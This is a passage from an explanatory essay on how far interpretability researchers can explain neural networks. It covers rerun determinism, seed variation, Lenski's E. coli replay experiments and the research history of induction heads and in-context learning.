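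The shortcut works only for lasting changes. If a structure formed at checkpoint 10 and had gone by checkpoint 60, a test at checkpoint 512 would not show that it had existed. To find it, the researcher would have to test many more checkpoints, which is slower than the shortcut but still takes far less compute than training again.

### How exact the reruns are

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. With the model's *temperature* set to zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it often doesn't. The company sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Suiche points out in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*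 that they all began with the same 102 tokens before diverging.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

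A server processes several people's requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how its software divides long sums into blocks. How busy the server is can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. This is usually harmless, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

Many engineers had instead blamed the fact that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and may finish them in any order. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, found the argument against this explanation convincing. A language model producing text typically performs no additions whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

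Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. Suiche called this a fundamental trade-off between guaranteed identical results and speed. Within weeks, however, developers had built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and worked to keep it fast, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They also wanted to make reinforcement learning, one kind of training, reproducible.

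Researchers can usually rerun a network exactly only if they run it themselves with suitable software, rather than through a company's busy servers. Rounding differences rarely matter for a single ablation, since their effects are tiny compared with those of removing an important part. They matter more in training, where each step builds on the last and small differences can grow over many thousands of steps.

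### The same training with a different seed

Training also involves deliberate randomness. A *random seed* is a number that determines the software's "random" choices, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. Repeating the training with the same seed and deterministic software gives the same network. Changing only the seed gives a different network trained by the same procedure.

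The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that any replay would follow a radically different path. Researchers can run a version of this experiment on neural networks by retraining them with only the random seed changed.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs for each of five sizes of small language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Of the 50 runs, 45 were new. The runs mostly followed the same timetable. The models began to answer better than chance around step 1,000 of 143,000. Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 100,000, and models of the same size ended with similar accuracy.

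Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often two models give the same answer, and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, if the models chose each option equally often, chance agreement would be 25 per cent and a kappa of 0.5 would mean 62.5 per cent agreement. Two models with the same recipe and almost the same score would then disagree on more than a third of the questions.

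Two of the ten largest models did worse than the rest, with sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases, and found that these two had departed from the usual sequence of phases long before their scores fell. But the researchers could not reliably predict a run's final performance until at least step 120,000, when training was more than four-fifths complete.

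This variation limits what a researcher can learn from a single network. An explanation of why the network gets a particular question right may describe an accident of its seed rather than anything the training recipe tends to produce. Similarly, an exact rerun with one change shows what the change did in that run, but the researcher needs to try several seeds to find out whether it usually has that effect.

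Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher and one of van der Wal's co-authors, makes use of this variation. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she described training many models that differ only in their random choices and checking whether a structure and a behaviour tend to occur together. If they do, the two are probably linked, and the evidence is much stronger than a single finished model could provide.

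### Who can rerun the training

Simon and colleagues describe deep-learning experiments as unusually easy to replicate. That is true of small networks, but even van der Wal and colleagues, who did fifty training runs on about 300 billion tokens each, stopped at 410 million weights because of the computing cost. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a single run of a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2,900 times as much computation as all fifty runs together. A company with that much computing power has a strong reason to use it to train a better model instead of repeating an old one.

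Outsiders usually don't even have records of a model's training. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share its training checkpoints, and that the chance to study more than one run of a large model is even rarer. Most researchers study public models instead of frontier ones, and Van der Wal and colleagues list several collections of these.

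| Collection | Models | Training runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size of BERT, an older type of language model | 25 | The final model for each run, plus 28 earlier checkpoints for five of them |
| Mistral | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million weights | 10 in all | 600 per run |
| Pythia | Ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights | One per size | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias | Five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights | Ten per size, counting the original Pythia runs | 154 per run |

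They also mention ten runs of a model with seven billion weights, whose checkpoints remained private.

On a Pythia run, the halving method needs at most eight tests, but for most of training it can only date a change to within 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. Researchers who can train small models themselves can go further, and some have altered the architecture to change when induction heads form.

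It is uncertain how well findings from small models apply to large ones. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how models of different sizes represented grammar and meaning during training, and found curves of almost the same shape, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But their largest model was only about 29 times the size of their smallest, and a model with 400 billion weights would be almost 1,000 times the size of their largest. A behaviour that appears only in the largest models may have no counterpart in the models that outsiders can rerun.

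### The history that networks lack, and the one they have

Another supposed advantage of networks is that they have no evolutionary history. Biologists study the products of billions of years of evolution, most of which left no record. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reviews the zoologist Geerat Vermeij's study of 78 major innovations in the history of life. Vermeij found that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. Those 23 were older on average, so extinction and gaps in the fossil record might have hidden other cases, and he could not establish that any of them was truly unique.

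Evolution also leaves behind parts that have lost their original function, such as the human tailbone, so someone who assumes every part has a present use may spend years looking for one. Other parts have several uses. Feathers keep a bird warm, help it fly and attract mates, so no single purpose explains their form.

Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that networks have a history too, in their training, and criticises methods that look only at the finished network. She compares these methods to the old European belief that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick is a generous host, when the evolution of cuckoos suggests the bird is being tricked. Some structures in a network may likewise be leftovers from early training, or side effects that never did anything useful. Others may have been needed only so that something else could develop.

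There is good evidence of a leftover in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Like other such networks, it contains *class-selective* neurons, which respond much more strongly to one category of picture than to the rest. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this with an index that is essentially

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

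where a is the neuron's average response to its favourite category and b its average response to all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Such neurons look important, but ablating the most selective ones in the early and middle layers of the finished network did less damage than ablating neurons at random.

Checkpoints showed that selectivity in these layers rose sharply during the first *epoch* (one pass through the training pictures) and then fell over the next few. Ablating the selective neurons did more harm during this early period than later. Ranadive and colleagues then reran the training five times per condition, with a penalty on selectivity in these layers. A strong penalty from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but when the same penalty began after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as usual. So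 the selective neurons were useful early in training and mostly unnecessary by the end.

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing a network from developing these neurons improves its performance, but Ranadive and colleagues found that the effect depended on how strong the penalty was and, above all, on when it began. They studied only one type of network and one set of pictures, so other networks may differ.

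Saphra is therefore right that networks have a history and that people can be misled if they ignore it. But the experiment also shows that this history is much easier to study than an animal's. Ranadive and colleagues could look at every epoch, go back to the beginning and remove the early stage, which no biologist can do with the evolution of the tailbone. Saphra's advice relies on this access. She recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which adds very little work, and says that causal claims still need interventions.

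She describes a case from her own research in which text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into separate clusters that handled new kinds of example differently. The split might have been lasting, or one cluster might have contained slower models that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints saved during training showed that some models moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. Without these checkpoints, only the finished models would have remained, and they were consistent with both explanations.

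A recorded history still needs explaining. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represented pictures in similar ways at the start of training, and suggested that the late layers were using selective neurons in the early ones as a shortcut. They didn't know why the network learned less well later without this shortcut. Training also doesn't ensure that each part ends up with one function, and single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things.

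### Bacteria that researchers can replay

Biologists often lack a record of how organisms evolved, but not always. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it regrows over about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. These samples are much like training checkpoints, and researchers can use them to test directly how much replay speeds up an explanation.

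The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which ordinary *E. coli* cannot absorb when oxygen is present. In January 2003 one population turned unusually cloudy because it contained many more cells. As Blount recounts, the laboratory suspected contamination and ended the population. In March researchers restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and within three weeks it was cloudy again. The bacteria had evolved to eat citrate. The first weak citrate-eaters had appeared by about generation 31,500.

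By then each population had gone through billions of mutations, according to the abstract reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. The ability may have taken so long to evolve because it required a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. In that case, bacteria from every period should have the same small chance of evolving it again. Alternatively, it may have depended on earlier mutations, in which case later bacteria should have a better chance.

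Blount, Borland and Lenski published the test in 2008. They revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate-eaters arose among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. In all, they replayed evolution from 270 *clones*, each descended from a single cell. The thirteen that produced citrate-eaters all came from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had evidently made the trait more likely to evolve.

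The genetic explanation came four years later, when Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) published *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. They sequenced 29 genomes from the population. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In every citrate-eater they sequenced, the duplication of a stretch of DNA had placed a copy of *citT* next to a *promoter* (a genetic switch) that works when oxygen is present.

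They tested this much as interpretability researchers test a circuit. When they inserted the new arrangement into a clone that could not eat citrate, the clone began to eat it, though very weakly. Thirteen descendants of a citrate-eater had lost the ability, and all of them had also lost the duplication. Adding many copies of the arrangement produced strong growth, similar to that of bacteria from generation 33,000. The population itself had also evolved extra copies.

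Replay saved years of waiting. At 6.6 generations a day, a population takes about 13 years to reach generation 31,500 without interruptions, while bacteria revived from a sample frozen at generation 30,000 get there in less than eight months. Replay also settled the dispute about the long wait within about five years of the population first turning cloudy, but it did not identify the preparatory mutations. Blount and colleagues concluded that there were at least two and suspected one in a gene called *arcB*, but they repeatedly failed to move it between strains to test this.

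Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, judged it unrealistic to narrow down the mutations with more replays, because citrate-eaters hardly ever arose, even after months of evolution. They instead inserted an active *citT* gene into the ancestor and 23 later strains that could not eat citrate. The gene seemed to give the ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent. It harmed 11 of the later strains, and reduced the competitive fitness of five of them by more than 20 per cent.

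This changed the explanation. Early in the experiment, eating a little citrate would probably have helped, but other mutations helped more and their carriers took over. Some later strains were worse off with the active gene. The ability to eat citrate became likely to last only after further mutations removed this disadvantage and competition from other improvements slowed.

The successful bacteria also carried traces of their history. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, a mutation that had helped the first weak citrate-eaters survive became harmful once their descendants used citrate well, and later mutations reversed its effect. Someone who saw only the final bacteria would have struggled to guess why the earlier mutation was there.

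Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, think the long wait is misleading and object to treating the result as a simple illustration of Gould's view. Their own laboratory had obtained citrate-eaters much faster by selecting for them directly. The findings are compatible, because the replays tested what would happen under Lenski's daily routine, and a different routine can make the same change easy. A replay therefore shows what happens under particular conditions, and the same is true when researchers rerun a network's training.

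Network researchers would have avoided several of these difficulties. Lenski's group could not make the same random mutations happen again, so it needed 270 clones to show a pattern, whereas network researchers can repeat every step of a training run exactly. They can also move a set of weights from one checkpoint to another in seconds, without risking the kind of failure that blocked the test of *arcB*. But they would have lacked the knowledge that Blount and colleagues started with. Biologists had understood promoters for decades, and by 1998 they had shown that a very active *citT* gene lets *E. coli* eat citrate when oxygen is present, so Blount and colleagues knew which gene to examine and what kind of change to look for. For most behaviours of a large language model, nobody has a comparable list of candidate causes.

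## Induction heads as an example of fast identification

Researchers quickly found a candidate cause for one important behaviour of language models, *in-context learning*. This is when a model uses what is in its prompt to get better at a task or prediction, with no change to its weights. The candidate is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, uses induction heads as a case study three times. If access to a network's insides leads to fast explanations, the effect should be visible here.

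### Few-shot prompts and toy models

People noticed in-context learning in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. A user could write "sea = mer, dog = chien, house =" and the model would continue with "maison", although nobody had changed its weights to teach it the task. Giving a model a few worked examples like this is called *few-shot* prompting.

Researchers found the induction head in models much smaller than GPT-3, which has 96 layers and alternates attention with *MLP layers*, ordinary layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers with only one or two layers of attention and no MLP layers.

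"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" rewrites the arithmetic of small attention-only transformers as an equivalent sum of separate paths from the input tokens to the output scores. Each path reduces to tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, one table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read, but the largest entries often make sense. For example, a head in a one-layer model might raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at".

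The tables also reveal mistakes. One table determines which earlier word a head attends to, and another determines how that word affects the output. A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" therefore makes "mind" and "bay" more likely after either word. This favours "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors by reading the weights.

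### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

In two-layer models they found a more powerful method of copying. Take the text "Ada Lovelace met Babbage, and Ada", and treat each word as one token. The model should predict "Lovelace" next, and two heads in different layers produce this result:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies across the word that stands there. The position of "Lovelace" now holds two pieces of information, that the word here is "Lovelace" and that the word before it is "Ada".
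2. In the second layer, at the final "Ada", the induction head scores each earlier position by how well its stored "word before" matches the current word. "Lovelace" gets the highest score, because its stored previous word is "Ada".
3. The induction head copies the word at that position, which raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word.

A single layer can't do this. A head's score for attending from position *i* to an earlier position *j* is

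$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

where the *W*s are matrices of weights and *x* is the information stored at a position. In the first layer, *x* contains only the word at that position and its place in the text. Nothing at "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it until a previous-token head has put that information there.

The method doesn't depend on what the words mean, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where the model could not rely on anything it had learned about English. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fit the explanation. If a head copies, attending to a token should mostly raise that same token's score, and if it matches, identical tokens should score highly with each other. On a summary statistic for each property, all the induction heads were at the extreme end.

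Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the finding and tested the explanation more strictly. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's performance remained. Attending only to the previous word preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved only about 65 per cent of the induction head's contribution, and letting it match two words in a row added another 10 points. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution was still unexplained, even though the transformer had only two layers.

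### The wider claim of March 2022

Three months after the toy models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might also provide most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". They measured in-context learning by how much easier text becomes to predict as the context grows, rather than by few-shot performance. To do this, they compared a model's average loss on the 50th token of a passage with its average loss on the 500th.

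"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, at many points in training. In the larger models, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th was below 0.15 until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, and it hardly changed after that. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a gap of 0.4 means that this probability was typically e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Small models changed just as abruptly, somewhat earlier in training.

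Induction heads formed in the same period, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never gained much in-context learning. But many other things could have changed at the same time, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened.

They altered the architecture so that a single layer would be enough. A *key* is the part of a position's information that other positions match against. In the altered models, each key blends in the key of the previous token:

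$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The value of *s*, a number between 0 and 1, is learned separately for each head during training. With this change, a head can match on the previous word without help from another layer. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now improve and deeper models should improve sooner, and both happened.

They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models with only attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in the large models. They estimated that the computation needed to ablate every head grows as the number of weights to the power 1.33, because a bigger model has more heads and each run takes more computation. Their largest model had 1,000 times as many weights as the smallest in its series, so a full set of ablations would have needed about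 10,000 times as much computation.

The evidence for large models came partly from examples. In the model with 13 billion weights, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract work. When a passage gave the same sentence in several languages, one head attended to the word whose translation came next. Another worked on short phrases that each followed one of four patterns, such as a month and then an animal. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier phrases with the same pattern, so "January bird" matched "April fish" better than "grey bird". These heads seemed to match similar items as well as identical ones, as the wider claim requires. However, a few examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

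Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The most worrying rival explanation in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that other mechanisms might form at the same moment as induction heads. Induction heads need heads in different layers to work together, and large models have room for many other such combinations. Each model was also trained only once, and apart from one experiment with a different dataset, models in the same series saw the same text in the same order.

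### Few-shot tasks depend more on other heads

In 2023 and 2024, two groups independently found a rival explanation to induction heads in *function vectors*, patterns of activation that represent a task. If researchers extract the vector for "give the opposite" from a model and add it to the model's activations on a new prompt, the model tends to give opposites even when the prompt contains no examples.

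Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry these vectors with induction heads, in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. To find *function-vector heads*, they:

1. recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task;
2. shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer taught the task;
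3. inserted the head's average output into the model as it processed these spoiled prompts;
4. measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlapped. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both. But function-vector heads tended to have higher induction scores than most other heads, and induction heads had fairly high function-vector scores, so removing one group could also partly disrupt the function of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads and the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

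On 19 few-shot tasks, in models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did far more, and the difference grew with model size. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million weights. Two groups had used the same name for two abilities, each of which depends mainly on a different set of heads.

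Yin and Steinhardt also used saved checkpoints to follow heads through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps the model learn the more complex mechanism. The heads might instead do both jobs at once, but removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did serious damage, which is hard to explain if the two jobs depend on each other.

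If induction heads drive few-shot learning, encouraging them should improve it. Sabry and Belz tried this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (September 2025). They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, followed by the same 20 again, into the training text of some models and gradually phased them out. They trained other models on ordinary text alone, with the same amount of computation. The snippets made copying heads appear in earlier layers in the two smaller model sizes, but did not reliably improve few-shot results at any size. For models with a billion weights, training on ordinary text alone gave the best results on 19 simple tasks, such as choosing an item from a list.

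Removing the strongest 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer changed the average score on these tasks as follows:

| Weights | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | With copying snippets, induction heads removed | With copying snippets, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
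| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models depended more on induction heads that had formed without encouragement. The results are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model apparently made it 17 per cent better. Even so, the results show that a head can pass every test for copying without mattering much to the model's performance. Sabry and Belz compared induction heads with random heads, not function-vector heads, so the harm they measured from removing induction heads doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt.

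In October 2026, new evidence partly restored the case that induction heads matter for in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with three billion weights and 36 layers. A "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 by duplicating some of them during training, and a "looped" model applied one block of layers twice. Removing a large enough share of the induction heads reduced few-shot ability more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The grown and looped models also lost more of their advantage on later tokens.

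Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks in all three models, so the change was one of degree. But it shows that the answer depends on how the model is built. The grown model's history may explain why. Kapl and colleagues traced its twelve strongest induction heads back through the duplications and found that ten descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had four layers.

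### How much of the copying the two heads explain

Despite the few-shot dispute, nobody doubts the original discovery that induction heads copy. But the two-head circuit doesn't account for all the copying in ordinary language models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five known induction heads provided only 60.8 per cent of a model's improvement on repeated random tokens. Much of the rest came from neighbouring heads that seemed to contribute almost nothing when researchers removed them one at a time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, among eight small models, removing the strongest induction head clearly hurt copying in three but had a weak or uncertain effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP layer next to the head often hurt copying at least as much.

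*What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) helps explain why MLP layers matter and contains the best evidence that people understand the circuit. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 100 million words of English, erased everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on new text. It learned much faster than a fresh model, even though it had to learn every token from scratch.

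Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of the trained model into a model with random weights to find out what the trained model had kept. The first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads produced 79 per cent of the head start. The first layer with six random heads produced 37 per cent. When they replaced the circuit in the trained model with random weights, only 6 per cent of the head start remained.

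They then built the circuit by hand, using statistics from the trained model to set its strength but copying none of the weights. After 30 million words, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 70.5 for the model with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 for the trained model and 88.4 for one that had started from random weights. The circuit therefore passes Jonas and Kording's synthetic-replacement test, but only for an early advantage in a small model, and most of that advantage disappears once an ordinary model forms its own induction heads.

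The hand-built version needed an MLP, which the toy models lacked. A previous-token head has to attend one position back whatever the words are, and in this model it relied on a constant signal from the first layer's MLP. When Fittschen and colleagues set that MLP's output to zero, one previous-token head's attention to the preceding word fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average value, the attention was 1.00. Elhage and colleagues could not have found this dependence because they had removed the MLP layers to make their models easier to interpret.

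### How the heads form

Knowing what a circuit does not explain why training produces it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) borrowed an idea from optogenetics and held chosen activations fixed throughout training. Using small transformers and artificial data, they identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change seen when induction heads form.

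Researchers can also predict when the change will come. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of tokens a model processes before its induction heads begin to form:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

B is the number of passages the model processes in each training step, and C is their length in tokens. Doubling B increases the number of training tokens needed before the heads form by about 55 per cent, and doubling C increases it by about 30 per cent. The number of weights makes no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted timings had a correlation of 0.986 with the actual timings. Anyone can now use the fitted formula to estimate the timing before training starts, but it doesn't explain why the exponents have these values.

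Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied why induction heads emerge, using a simplified two-layer transformer trained to read a list of item–label pairs and give the label for one of the items. They proved that, starting from weights of zero, training can move the model in only 19 directions, however many weights it has. In experiments, only three of these directions mattered, and together they made up an induction head.

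The three parts emerge in a fixed order because each gives the next something to improve on:

1. The output layer comes first. Before the heads have learned where to attend, they return an average of everything in the list, which includes the right label, so passing this average on is better than nothing.
2. Next, the second layer learns to match the item in question. It can do this because the untrained first layer already leaves a faint trace of each item at its label.
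3. Finally, the first layer learns to attend firmly from each label to its item, which makes the match much sharper.

For a list of N pairs, the output layer takes time proportional to N and the other two parts take time proportional to N², so doubling the list makes the whole head take about four times as long. The proof of this timing relies on further simplifications, such as assuming that the inputs are perfectly distinct from one another and that only the three parts learn.

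The theory doesn't yet extend to real language models. Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the length of the passages cut the number of training *steps* before induction heads appeared by about a third, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that longer lists slow learning. Both findings can be right, because a longer passage of real text contains more repetition, and a language model learns from every token, not just the last. A theory covering both cases would have to include these effects.

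### A short lag and a long one

Whether this was a fast explanation depends on what people wanted to explain.

| What researchers explained | When | Time since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| How two-layer, attention-only models copy repeated text | December 2021 | Under two years |
| Most of the improvement on later tokens, in small attention-only models | March 2022 | Under two years |
| Few-shot learning in large models | Incomplete in late 2026 | More than six years |

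Researchers quickly identified an important component behind the phenomenon, even counting from GPT-2, which would add a little over a year. They still don't have a full account. They know which heads matter most for few-shot tasks in many models, but Yin and Steinhardt could only speculate about what function-vector heads compute, and they left open whether other mechanisms are involved. Kapl and colleagues have since shown that the balance between the heads changes with how a model is built.

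The short lag also makes the field look somewhat faster than it is, because nobody began with few-shot learning and searched for its cause. Chris Olah noticed the bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model, and he and his colleagues already knew of a component that could explain it. They then chose a measure of in-context learning that covers any improvement from context. The choice was reasonable and they stated it openly, but this measure suited induction heads better than few-shot performance would have.

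### How much one success can prove

Access made identification faster. The researchers could build a transformer simple enough to read, multiply out its weights, test it on random tokens and remove its heads one by one. They could also change the architecture and retrain, which gave them evidence of a cause rather than just a coincidence in timing. Neuroscientists can't build a simpler brain that still performs the task they are studying. The evidence was also stronger where the researchers had more access. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints and a full set of ablations for each small model, but at most 15 checkpoints and no ablations for each large one, and for the large models they had to rely on correlations.

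The same work suggests that full access to a system is not enough to explain it quickly. Elhage and colleagues could read and change every weight in an MLP layer as easily as in an attention layer, yet they reported "much less success" with MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. The team and the tools were the same, so the difference must lie in the layers themselves or in the ideas people had for describing them. The crucial step for attention was a new way of writing the equations, which anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could have attempted two years earlier.

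The few-shot dispute supports the same conclusion. Ablations before 2025 had suggested that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks, but researchers could not separate these heads from function-vector heads until someone had thought of function vectors. However, function vectors came from easy experiments in which researchers moved activations from one prompt to another, and Yin and Steinhardt could correct the earlier view by testing a dozen public models. Few corrections in neuroscience are so easy to make. This is a fair argument for the cautious claim that access helps, but we can't use it to estimate how long the next concept will take to arrive.

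Induction heads were also an unusually easy target. Exact copying has a precise definition and can be tested cleanly with random tokens. It appears in models with only two layers, and learning it changes the loss curve visibly, so people can spot it without looking inside the model. Flattery and skill at writing software have no known two-layer version and no equivalent of the random-token test. People also cite induction heads because the search succeeded, so the example is little guide to how often such searches fail. It shows that researchers with full access can get from a puzzling behaviour to a working part of its mechanism in about two years. It is much weaker evidence that they will explain deep learning as a whole unusually fast, since after more than six years they are still arguing about in-context learning, the behaviour that made GPT-3 famous.

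## Made by people but not designed

Alan Turing expected that people would one day build machines whose workings they could not follow. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, whereas ordinary programmers try to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. In-context learning fits Turing's description. OpenAI's engineers built GPT-3 and could read every weight in it, but none of them had written a procedure for learning from a prompt, so they could not look up how the model did it.

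One objection to optimism about explaining neural networks is that makers usually understand what they make because they designed it, and nobody designed the parts of a trained network. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei borrows a phrase from Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, to say that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training similarly: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Amodei is still optimistic, and would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

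### What people choose

The choices behind a small network fit on a page. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, list the ones they made for a model trained on children's stories:

- **Architecture:** five layers, each with eight attention heads and 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can affect the output at each token.
- **Data:** TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4.
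- **Objective:** predict the next token.
- **Learning rule:** a common variant of gradient descent, run for 300,000 steps that shrink on a fixed schedule.

After training, one neuron responded to the moral at the end of a story and another to loud noises. Korznikov and colleagues hadn't designed either neuron to do this. They learned what each one responded to by looking at the passages that activated it, much as a neuroscientist would.

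### What a design gives an investigator

In a designed system, each part has a stated function. If the plans label one block of a chip "adder", an investigator can test whether it adds, knows that a wrong sum is a fault, and can stop once the sums are correct. Without the label, a wrong sum might be a fault or the correct output of a part that does something else. Each new investigator can also use the existing names and documents instead of starting again.

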